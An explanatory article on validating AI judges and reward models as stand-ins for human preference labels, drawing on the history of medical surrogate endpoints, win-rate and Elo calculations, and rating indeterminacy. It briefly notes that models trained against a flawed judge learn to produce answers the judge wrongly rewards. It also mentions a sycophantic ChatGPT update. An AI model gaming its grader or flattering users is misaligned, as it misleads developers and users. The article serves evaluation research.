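# When an AI judge can validly stand in for human preference judgments

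## AI judges, human preference labels and surrogate endpoints

An AI judge is a language model, or another model trained for the purpose, that grades answers written by AI systems or picks the better of two. Developers want to know whether readers would prefer the answers of a new version of a system to those of the old one. Asking readers takes days and costs money, so developers ask an AI judge instead and treat its verdicts as if people had given them. A record of which of two answers a person or model judged better is called a preference label.

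A medical trial that should count strokes may measure blood pressure instead, because the result comes sooner. Medical researchers call this substitute measure a surrogate endpoint. Statisticians have spent decades working out when a surrogate can be trusted, and most of what they learned, including from surrogates that failed, applies to AI judges.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

Suppose a team runs a customer-support assistant, a language model that answers customers by following a long written prompt. The team has revised the prompt and, before adopting the revision, wants to find out whether people would prefer the new answers without asking any people. The team is invented, but similar teams exist. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe how the bank Nubank developed an assistant for customers whose card had not arrived.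 Nubank used AI judges' scores to exclude unpromising versions and tested ten versions on live customers, starting each at 1 percent of traffic.

The hypothetical team collects 1,000 past questions and has the assistant answer each one twice, once under each prompt. For every question, the judge receives the question, the two answers labelled A and B, and an instruction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the instruction used in that study, which tells the model to act as an impartial judge, consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and disregard the length and order of the answers. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a code for A, B or a tie.

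Telling an AI judge to ignore the order of two answers does not make it do so. Zheng and colleagues had one model write two similar answers to each of their questions, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24 percent, and in 75 percent it favoured whichever answer came first. These models date from 2023, and the test was hard, since even a person would have struggled to tell some of the answers apart. A simple remedy is to show the judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. A split result counts as a tie. Drawing the order at random for each question requires half as many judgments, and the effect of position cancels out over a large number of questions.

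Some AI judges grade one answer at a time instead of comparing two, either on a scale of one to ten or against a checklist. Nubank's judges, for example, mark whether a reply is concise enough. Evaluators then compare the old and new versions by the difference in their average grades rather than by a count of wins. A reward model also grades answers one at a time. Developers train it on a large collection of preference labels until it assigns higher numbers to the answers people tend to choose.

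### From verdicts to win rates and ratings

Suppose the judge prefers the new answer on 540 of the 1,000 questions, prefers the old one on 400, and declares 60 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the new prompt's win rate is (540 + 30) / 1,000, or 57 percent. A revision that made no difference to the judge would score near 50 percent, so the judged effect of the change is seven percentage points. The human effect, which is what the team really wants to know, is the same quantity calculated from people's verdicts.

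For two versions a win rate is enough. For twenty there are 190 possible pairs, and a version's average win rate depends on which opponents it happened to meet. The usual way out is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every system $i$ a single strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that the chance of $i$ beating $j$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

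The strengths are easier to read on the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the usual conversion, $R_i = 1500 + (400/\ln 10)\,\theta_i$, and the chance of a win becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. The team's 57 percent win rate corresponds to a gap of 49 points. A gap of 100 points corresponds to 64 percent, and one of 200 points to 76 percent.

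A third prompt shows how several win rates turn into one set of ratings. Say that prompt B beats prompt A 64 percent of the time, and prompt C beats B 64 percent of the time. If the rating model held exactly, C would stand 200 points above A and beat it 76 percent of the time. Suppose C beats A only 70 percent of the time. No set of ratings fits all three results, so the calculation finds the ratings that make the full set of verdicts most probable. With equally many comparisons for each pair, it places B 83 points above A and C 83 points above B, which implies win rates of 62, 62 and 72 percent. These differ slightly from the observed rates because each prompt has only one rating.

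The best-known ratings of this kind come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor writes a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site shows the names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published the first leaderboard after about a week, using 4,700 votes. They used the original chess method, which adjusts both models' ratings after each vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report that the site switched to a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes together, which they consider better for statistical estimation. Arena, the company that grew out of the site and was previously called LMArena, still uses that model in its published ranking code.

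*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* uses the same formula to calculate ratings whether the verdicts come from people or AI judges. A reader therefore can't tell from a rating of 1,549 alone which kind of verdict produced it.

### What developers use judges for

The support team is using its judge to compare systems, which is the oldest and most visible use. Developers also use judges to supply labels for training. During a training run, the model produces many answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and the procedure makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. LMArena wrote in October 2024 that developers optimize most language models this way, in runs that can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in a comparison, because the model learns to produce the kinds of answer that the judge wrongly scored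 highly.

A judge can also provide an early signal before people have voted. On 30 July 2026, Arena added AutoEval to its leaderboards. When a new model appears, a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes compares its answers to real users' questions with those of other models to produce a provisional rating. Arena labels these ratings as automatic and updates them once enough people have voted.

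AI judges are attractive in large part because they are fast. Arena's reward model ranks a new model in under an hour, while human votes take days. In early 2024, according to Chiang and colleagues, Arena received one or two thousand votes a day for more than 50 models. The other attraction is lower cost. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard, but "exceptionally slow and costly".

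"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) did much to make it common to use AI judges in place of human ones. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged the answers. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. The finding that a strong judge agrees with people in over 80 percent of cases, as often as people agree among themselves, comes from this study.

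The 85 percent figure covers only 859 of 1,343 votes on the opening questions, because it excludes ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Over all the votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent agreement between people and 33 percent for random answering. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70 percent of the untied votes for closely matched models to nearly all for very unequal ones. Two prompts for the same assistant are probably fairly closely matched.

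### Surrogate and true outcome

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the true outcome, the event that matters to the patient. Blood pressure is the textbook example, with stroke as the true outcome. Ellenberg (1993) explains in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering blood pressure brings a patient no immediate benefit. Doctors care about it because trials have amply shown that drugs that lower it also reduce heart attacks and strokes. Because of those trials, the makers of a new blood-pressure drug need only show that it lowers blood pressure, not that it prevents strokes. Ellenberg wants a surrogate because it can be quicker, easier or cheaper to observe than the true outcome, and developers have much the same reasons for wanting an AI judge.

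The evidence that justified using blood pressure as a substitute for stroke came from studies of treatments. Knowing that people with high blood pressure have more strokes would not have been enough, because a drug might lower blood pressure without changing the risk of stroke. A surrogate can even improve while the true outcome gets worse, as with the drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but were associated with more deaths. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice set a strict condition for calling a measure a surrogate. Once one knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment should give no further information about the true outcome.

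Zheng and colleagues described GPT-4 "as a surrogate for humans", and the medical sense of "surrogate" fits. The table uses letters that statisticians commonly use.

| | In a drug trial | For the support team |
|---|---|---|
| Z, the treatment | new drug or placebo | new prompt or old prompt (the change) |
| S, the surrogate | blood pressure | the AI judge's verdict |
| Y, the true outcome | stroke | the verdict of a stated group of people on a stated question |

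The comparison is imperfect in two ways, one that makes the judge a weaker surrogate than blood pressure and one that makes it easier to check. First, high blood pressure helps cause strokes, so a drug that lowers it acts on the disease itself. The judge's verdict doesn't cause the human verdict. Both are reactions to the same pair of answers, and a prompt can change something that the judge reacts to and people do not. Second, the true outcome is far easier to get. Finding out whether a patient has a stroke may take ten years, but the support team can show people any pair of answers and have their verdicts within days, so it can check the judge whenever it is willing to pay for the labels.

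### Four levels at which a judge can be valid

"The judge is valid" can mean several things, and evidence for one may be little evidence for another. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) separates these meanings into four levels. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, is concerned with what users do, such as whether a customer's problem stays solved without a human agent, but the levels also apply when the outcome is what people prefer.

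| Level | What the support team would ask | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers (item-level agreement) | Do the judge and a person pick the same answer from a pair? | The share of pairs on which they agree |
| Ranking of systems | Does the judge put a set of different assistants in the same order as people do? | A comparison of two leaderboards |
| Within one change (within-change surrogacy) | Once the judge's verdict is known, does it still help to know which prompt wrote the answer? | Verdicts from the judge and from people on the same answers, under both prompts |
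| Across many changes (cross-change surrogacy) | Over many revisions, does the judged effect predict the human effect? | A record of past revisions with both effects measured |

Preference labels have an advantage at the third level because a judge and a person can read the same two answers. In Schultzberg's setting, the judge scores a reply and the outcome is a user's later behaviour, so there is no single item on which to observe both.

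Most published validation concerns the first two levels. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) find that developers usually validate judges by exact agreement with human labels, which does not correct for chance agreement. According to *Judge's Verdict* (2025), early studies typically relied on correlation with human judgments. Arena's test of AutoEval belongs to the second level. Arena trained its reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026, rated the models released after that date, and found a rank correlation above 0.98 with later ratings from human votes. When two models truly differed by more than ten points, AutoEval picked the better one over 90 percent of the time. A ten-point gap on the Elo scale means the better model wins about 51.4 percent of the time.

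The support team, though, is deciding whether to adopt a change, and it is hard to dispute Schultzberg's argument that a decision based only on the judge's verdicts rests on the fourth level. High agreement on single answers does not even establish whether people prefer the new version to the old one. For example, if there are no ties, a judge might prefer the new answer in 570 of 1,000 pairs and agree with people on 850 of them (85 percent). If the 150 disagreements split evenly, with 75 in each direction, people also prefer the new answer in 570 pairs. If the judge chose the new answer and people chose the old one in all 150, people prefer the new answer in only 420 pairs, which means they find the revised assistant worse.

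Ranking models well does not show that a judge can reliably compare revisions of a prompt. Models from different companies differ in many ways, and a judge can rank them well by noticing the large differences. A revised prompt may change little besides the length or tone of the responses. To learn how far it can trust its judge on such revisions, a team needs earlier ones that both the judge and people evaluated, which a team that has always relied on its judge will not have.

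## How surrogate endpoints misled medicine

An AI judge that agrees with people on single answers resembles a laboratory measurement that correlates with patients' health. Doctors have repeatedly treated such a correlation as sufficient, and some of the drugs they prescribed as a result killed people. In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the statisticians Fleming and DeMets reviewed treatments that improved a measurement but left patients no better off, or worse off. They wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make" and argued that, for a measurement to serve as a surrogate, a treatment's effect on it must predict the treatment's effect on the outcome.

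### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

Some heart attack survivors have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. According to Fleming and DeMets, these extra beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely disabling irregular heartbeats. Eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year were taking them, although no trial had yet tested whether they prevented deaths.

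The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was that check, and its design favored the surrogate. The investigators first tried the drugs on each recruit and kept only those whose heart recordings showed that one of the drugs worked. The *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits passed this test and were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Every patient in the drug group had therefore already improved on the surrogate. The investigators also expected the drugs to help. DeMets notes in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that they set a one-sided statistical boundary for benefit and only an advisory one for harm.

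After an average of ten months, 33 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died of an irregular heartbeat or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count of 1,498 patients, 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo had died of an irregular heartbeat. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent) died from any cause. Later results showed that moricizine also raised the risk of death.

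Nobody has established exactly how the drugs killed patients. Lane and Tinker (2017) describe the leading suggestion in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*. The drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart muscle, and a slow signal can more easily travel in a circle and set off the same tissue again, starting a dangerous new rhythm. If that is right, the drugs removed the extra beats that doctors were counting while making a fatal rhythm more likely. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when the surrogate improves but the true outcome worsens.

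### Better cholesterol, denser bone, lower blood sugar

The drug torcetrapib improved two surrogates. It raised HDL cholesterol, which is associated with a lower risk of heart disease, and lowered LDL cholesterol, which is associated with a higher risk. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the trial, known as ILLUMINATE, that tested whether it also prevented heart attacks and strokes. All 15,067 patients took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and a randomly chosen half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72 percent and LDL had fallen by 25 percent.

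The investigators had planned to follow the patients for about four and a half years, but they stopped the trial after a median follow-up of 550 days because patients on torcetrapib were having more heart attacks and strokes and dying more often. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 1.2 percent of patients on torcetrapib died, compared with 0.8 percent of those not taking it. The drug raised the rate of death by 58 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 to 119 percent.

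Torcetrapib also had effects with no obvious link to cholesterol. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg, potassium fell, and the patients' salt balance changed in other ways, which Barter and colleagues saw as evidence of an "off-target effect". Patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often than the rest (0.9 percent against 1.5 percent), which is evidence against the obvious explanation that higher blood pressure caused the deaths. But this comparison was made after the fact and wasn't randomized, so it can't rule out blood pressure altogether, and the cause remains unknown.

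Sodium fluoride is an older case. Women lose bone after menopause, and thinner bones break more easily. Fluoride stimulates bone growth, and doctors prescribed it widely for osteoporosis although the FDA had never approved it for that use. One trial gave fluoride or a placebo to 202 women who already had spinal fractures and followed them for four years. Fluoride increased the density of the lower spine by 35 percent, but the women taking it had 72 new fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. They also had 163 spinal fractures, compared with 136 in the placebo group, a difference that chance could explain. According to Fleming and DeMets, the investigators concluded that fluoride had added bone and made it brittle.

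Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, pooled several trials and found much the same pattern, with denser spines, no fewer spinal fractures and, at higher doses, more fractures elsewhere. The preparation may matter, however. *Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis* describes a slow-release form that added about 5 percent to spinal bone mass in each of four treatment cycles and cut spinal fractures by 70 to 80 percent. Other preparations added a great deal of bone but prevented few fractures or none, so ranking the preparations by bone density alone might well have put the slow-release form last.

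Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, is the most disputed of these cases. It lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes, and Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, recount that American and European regulators approved it in 1999 and 2000 based on short trials that measured blood sugar. A 2007 meta-analysis pooled 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 percent higher on rosiglitazone (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 98 percent). The FDA added a prominent warning to the label. The European Medicines Agency (2010) later concluded that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks and recommended taking it off the market. In the United States it stayed available under restrictions.

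The evidence then shifted. A trial called RECORD had randomly assigned 4,447 patients either to rosiglitazone plus one of two standard diabetes drugs or to the two standard drugs together. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports the final result that, after an average of five and a half years, the two groups went to hospital or died from cardiovascular causes at practically the same rate (hazard ratio 0.99, interval 0.85 to 1.16). The result for heart attacks alone was inconclusive. An independent team re-examined the RECORD data at the FDA's request and confirmed the original findings. The FDA then lifted the prescribing restrictions in 2013, and FDA (2015) announced the end of the last special safety programme for the drug. Rosiglitazone never returned to the European market. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Avandia* page, the authorisation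 was still suspended when it expired in July 2015, and the company had chosen not to renew it.

The FDA's reversal concerned heart attacks, but the evidence on heart failure is firmer. European regulators knew from the start that rosiglitazone makes the body retain fluid, which can overload a weak heart, and in 2000 they barred its use in patients with heart failure. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) reanalyzed the individual records of 21,156 patients in 33 trials. The odds of heart failure were 54 percent higher on rosiglitazone (interval 14 to 109 percent). The odds of a heart attack were an estimated 17 percent higher, but the interval ran from 8 percent lower to 51 percent higher. We can therefore safely say that the drug lowered blood sugar and caused some heart failure, but the better-known claim that it caused heart attacks remains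 unproven.

### Four ways a surrogate fails

Fleming and DeMets sort the causes of surrogate endpoint failures into four kinds. They describe their assignment of real cases to these kinds as speculative, because doctors rarely understand a disease and a drug well enough to be certain.

A surrogate may correlate with a disease without being on the causal path to the outcome. Fleming and DeMets worried about this in a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer. The trial counted cancers found by biopsy. About 30 percent of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, and fewer than 3 percent will die of one. A drug that prevented only the harmless cancers would greatly improve the biopsy results without preventing any deaths. HDL cholesterol may also be off the causal path. Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy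 for Orphan Diseases*, note that raising it has not consistently reduced heart disease.

A disease may also cause harm in several ways, while the treatment affects only the one that involves the surrogate. The Concorde trial of the HIV drug zidovudine is a plausible example. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and doctors used the CD4 count as a surrogate for AIDS and death. The trial assigned 1,749 infected people without symptoms to start zidovudine at once or to wait until symptoms appeared. Over three years, immediate treatment kept CD4 counts 30 to 35 cells per cubic millimetre higher. But about as many people became ill or died in that group (175) as among those who waited (171).

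In other cases the treatment works without changing the surrogate, and a trial that measured only the surrogate would lead doctors to reject an effective drug. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have immune cells that swallow bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers expected interferon gamma to restore the killing, and first planned a trial just long enough to measure that in the laboratory. Before the trial began, they extended it so they could count infections. The drug reduced serious infections by 70 percent but had no detectable effect on the killing of bacteria, so under the first plan they would have concluded that it did nothing.

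The treatment may, finally, have effects of its own that have nothing to do with the disease process. Fleming and DeMets consider this the most plausible explanation in most cases, and it is the best single explanation for all four of the drugs described above. A surrogate that lies off the causal path can explain why a treatment does no good, and so can a treatment that acts on one path among several. Neither explains why patients on the treatment do worse than patients on a placebo. For that, the drug must be doing something else:

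- Encainide and flecainide probably made new, fatal rhythms more likely.
- Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and disturbed the body's salt balance, and may have done other harm that nobody has identified.
- Fluoride made new bone brittle.
- Rosiglitazone made patients retain fluid.

Fluoride's assignment is the least certain of these. One could also describe bone quality as a second path to fracture, which a density scan can't measure. The choice makes little practical difference, because a doctor who looked only at density would have missed the harm either way.

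### How much surrogate trials overstate a benefit

Individual disasters can't show how far surrogates mislead on average, so researchers compare whole groups of trials, an approach called meta-epidemiology. Ciani and colleagues published one such comparison in 2013, between trials whose main outcome was a surrogate and trials whose main outcome was something patients experience, such as death or illness. The surrogate trials showed larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.46 (95 percent interval 1.05 to 2.04).

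An odds ratio compares the odds of a good result with and without treatment, and a value of 1 means no effect. The ratio of odds ratios divides the typical odds ratio from surrogate trials by the typical one from final-outcome trials. If trials that counted illness and death found that treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.20, a ratio of 1.46 means that comparable surrogate trials would have found about 1.75. The interval is wide, ranging from a 5 percent exaggeration of the odds ratio, which hardly matters, to a doubling of it.

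Ciani and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they take the figure to mean that surrogate trials overestimate health benefits by more than 40 percent. They compared different trials, and even after statistical adjustment the two groups may have differed in the treatments tested or in how carefully the trials were run. Small or short trials tend to report larger effects whatever they measure, and researchers use surrogates largely so that trials can be small and short. A large effect on a surrogate can also be accurate. A drug may lower blood pressure a lot but prevent only a few strokes, and the error is to treat the size of the first effect as the size of the second.

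Wallach, Ciani and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, examined another source of exaggeration, the approval trials' estimates of a drug's effect on the surrogate itself. Of the 88 new drugs that the FDA approved on surrogates between 2005 and 2012, they could pair 27 with a later trial of the same drug, for the same condition, with the same surrogate, which gave 43 pairs of trials. In the 12 pairs where the surrogate was a yes-or-no result, the approval trials showed effects 50 percent larger on average than the later trials (ratio 1.5, interval 1.01 to 2.23). In the 31 pairs where the surrogate was a quantity on a scale, the effects did not differ on average.

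Both trials in a pair used the same surrogate, so a gap between surrogate and outcome can't explain that result. Selection probably explains part of it. A drug reaches the market because its first trials looked good, and some of those trials looked good by luck. Similarly, if a support team tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest judged win rate, that win rate is probably due in part to luck, whether an AI judge or people supplied the verdicts.

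### Surrogates that held up

Fleming and DeMets cite two of the large trials that supported the use of blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. In the Hypertension Detection and Follow-up Program, patients with mildly raised blood pressure received treatment in steps, beginning with diuretics (drugs that make the body pass more salt and water). Their total mortality fell by 17 percent. A later trial in older people, the Systolic Hypertension in the Elderly Program, used low doses of diuretics and confirmed the benefits for survival, heart attacks and strokes.

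Even here, Fleming and DeMets trust blood pressure as a surrogate only for the drugs that the trials had tested. By the mid-1990s, two newer classes of blood-pressure drug made up nearly half of all treatment, at up to 30 times the price of diuretics. No completed randomised trial had shown that either class prevented heart attacks or deaths in people whose only problem was high blood pressure. There were early signs that one class, the calcium channel blockers, might cause harm. Lowering pressure with a diuretic saves lives, but a new drug that lowers it just as far may also have other effects. That reasoning holds whatever later trials of those drugs showed. DeMets warns more generally that success for one drug does not guarantee success for the next, even within a class.

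Lowering cholesterol can lengthen life with one treatment but not with others. Fleming and DeMets describe a meta-analysis of 50 trials of older ways to lower it, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. Cholesterol fell by an average of 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent, about as doctors had hoped. But deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and overall mortality was 1 percent higher. In a later Scandinavian trial of simvastatin, a statin, cholesterol fell by 25 percent and overall mortality by 30 percent.

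HIV researchers used the CD4 count as a surrogate for progression to AIDS or death. Fleming and DeMets review 16 large trials that measured both. The treatment delayed AIDS or death in eight trials, and the CD4 count improved significantly in seven of those eight. The treatment brought no such benefit in the other eight, but the count still improved significantly in six of them. The change in CD4 count therefore matched the clinical result in nine of the 16 trials, which Fleming and DeMets compare to tossing a coin.

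The other surrogate is viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets also doubted this one, because the new protease inhibitors reduced it substantially but only for a short time, and a brief reduction might not help patients live longer. Viral load has since gained acceptance, and Ayupova and colleagues use it as their example of a surrogate with real predictive value, because reductions in it reliably predict slower disease progression and a lower risk of AIDS. They say that evidence of predictive value should come from clinical trials, meta-analyses and population studies. Viral load also has the advantage of measuring the cause of the disease, since the loss of CD4 cells is one of the virus's effects.

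A surrogate can also be reliable for one outcome and not for another. In a trial of 1,441 people with diabetes that DeMets describes, tight control of blood sugar reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery on the eyes. Blood sugar was therefore a good guide to what would happen to these patients' sight, though rosiglitazone showed that it is a poor guide to what a drug will do to the heart. Doctors in the same trial also tracked tiny swellings in the blood vessels of the retina, an early sign of eye damage. At first, patients under tight control seemed to be doing worse by this measure, and the benefit appeared only with longer follow-up, which shows the danger of giving up on a treatment too early.

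### What the four ways predict for an AI judge

The idea of a causal path needs adjusting before it can apply to AI judges. A judge's verdict does not cause the human one, so every judge is, taken literally, off the causal path. The useful equivalent of a path is a quality of the answer that affects people's verdicts, such as accuracy, clarity or tone. A revised prompt changes some of these qualities, and problems arise when the judge and people respond to different ones.

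For each of the four ways, the table lists a predicted failure for the support team from the previous section. The predictions are based on analogy with medicine. To test one, the team would need verdicts from both the judge and people on the kind of revision described.

| How the surrogate fails | Medical example | Predicted failure of the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate is off the causal path | Biopsies that detect harmless prostate cancers | The judge favours a feature that used to accompany good answers, such as headings, but that people do not care about. A prompt that adds headings raises the judged win rate, while the human win rate stays near 50 percent. |
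| The treatment acts on only one of several paths | Zidovudine, which kept CD4 counts higher without delaying AIDS | The judge gives most of its weight to one quality that people value, such as clear wording. A prompt that improves the wording and nothing else has a much smaller human effect than judged effect. |
| The treatment bypasses the surrogate | Interferon gamma, which prevented infections without improving the laboratory measurements | A prompt improves something the judge cannot check, such as whether a delivery date matches the customer's order. People prefer the new answers, the judged win rate stays near 50 percent, and the team discards a good revision. |
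| The treatment has effects of its own outside the disease process | Encainide and flecainide, torcetrapib, fluoride, rosiglitazone | A prompt meant to make replies friendlier also makes the assistant leave out a step that customers need. The judge rewards the friendliness and overlooks the missing step, so the judged win rate rises while people prefer the old answers. |

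## Choosing the human judgment to be replaced and measuring agreement with it

A team that wants an AI judge to stand in for people should define precisely which human judgment it will replace. Investigators do the same before a drug trial begins, when they name the true outcome as, for example, "deaths from any cause within five years" rather than "better health". The term "human preference" doesn't specify whose preference it is, what question they answered, on which tasks, or how to combine the answers of people who disagree. Each of these choices can change which system wins, so the team should write them down before it sees any results.

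### Whose verdict, and on what question

The support team could ask its customers, paid crowd workers or its own experienced support agents. An agent knows whether the refund procedure in a reply exists. A customer doesn't, but can tell whether the reply makes sense to someone whose parcel is missing. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend experts whenever possible, because they want labels that come close to a correct answer. That is good advice for judging whether a reply is accurate, but customers are the experts on which reply they would rather receive.

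"Customers" may still be too broad a group. After a troubled update to ChatGPT, described below, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated a pool of raters in which a larger and a smaller group held different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test for replacing a human rater, even though it did not represent the smaller group. If the support team cares especially about customers who write in a second language, it needs to collect at least three labels per pair from those customers and test the judge separately on those labels.

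The wording of the question also matters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking each person twice won't reveal these differences if each applies their own reading consistently. "Which answer would you rather have received?" is less open to differing interpretations than "Which answer is more helpful?"

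A judge may also be good at one task and poor at a closely related one. When Calderon and colleagues had AI models label photographs of skin lesions, every model passed their test on colour features, such as the number of colours, but did poorly on shape features, such as asymmetry. If the support team intends to use its judge for both delivery questions and complaints, it should therefore test the judge on each separately.

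Finally, the team needs a rule for combining judgments when customers disagree. Suppose three customers judge every pair. On 60 percent of the pairs, two of the three prefer the new answer, and on the other 40 percent, all three prefer the old one. The new prompt wins 60 percent of the pairs by majority vote but receives only 40 percent of the votes. Both figures are correct, but the share of votes estimates how often a randomly chosen customer would prefer the new answer, which is probably what a company serving all its customers wants to know.

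### When more than one verdict is reasonable

A single rater could sometimes reasonably give the same item more than one rating. A customer comparing two answers, for example, might be happy with either, or prefer one for its speed and the other for its thoroughness. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater has one rating in mind but the raters differ. Most rating tasks use forced choice, which makes raters pick one option. If raters can instead mark every option they find reasonable, Guerdan and colleagues call the result a response set.

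Forced-choice labels don't show whether a rater also found another option reasonable. Suppose 40 of 100 people label a comment toxic and 60 label it not toxic. All 100 may be sure of their answer, or 18 of the 60 may have thought "toxic" was reasonable as well, so that 58 people in all would accept that label. A moderator who removes whatever at least half of people could reasonably call toxic would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced-choice labels are the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the response sets (the options raters find reasonable) from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several options seem right.

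The lost information can change which judge looks best, because judges and people may settle unclear cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on eleven rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model ten times per item for a single answer and, separately, for all reasonable answers. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the chance that a model would also accept the positive label after choosing the negative one ranged from 10 to 53 percent across models.

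On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh out of eight. When agreement was measured against response sets instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about what to remove were 30 percent less consistent with people's decisions.

This reversal depends on an assumption about how often people see a second option as reasonable. The human raters in these datasets had made only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled their response sets, using a range of values for this frequency taken from the AI models' behaviour. At the low end of the range, response sets were only slightly better for selecting judges than one forced-choice measure, which compares the distribution of human answers with that of the judge's answers. The experiment shows that the choice of labels can reverse a ranking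 of judges, but not how often this happens with real people.

The same problem can distort a win rate. Suppose customers and the judge would both accept either answer in 300 of 1,000 pairs, but have to choose one. The customers split evenly, giving the new prompt 150 wins, while the judge gives it 200. Those 50 extra wins make the judged win rate five percentage points too high, even though the judge and the customers don't actually disagree about these pairs.

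For comparisons of two answers, the remedy takes little effort. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined tie option. A team that already has forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of label for a small sample and use that sample to adjust the rest. In their experiments, 100 such items were enough to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

The support team might therefore write down this procedure. Customers who contacted support in the past month read a question and two answers in random order. They say which answer they would rather have received, or that they would be equally happy with either. Three customers judge each pair. The human win rate is the new prompt's share of the votes, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side.

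### Preference as a surrogate for benefit

Customers contact support because they want their parcel. Their preference between two replies is evidence of which one will help them get it, but it can be wrong. Preference is therefore a surrogate for the true outcome, the customer's benefit, and the AI judge is a surrogate for that preference. A judge that agreed perfectly with customers would also reproduce their mistakes about what benefits them.

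Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every recorded preference reflects an actual opinion. They searched two collections of human ratings for cases where one person had rated the same or equivalent material more than once. In PRISM, where people score models' answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. PluriHarms contained three pairs of equivalent requests, and a person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases.

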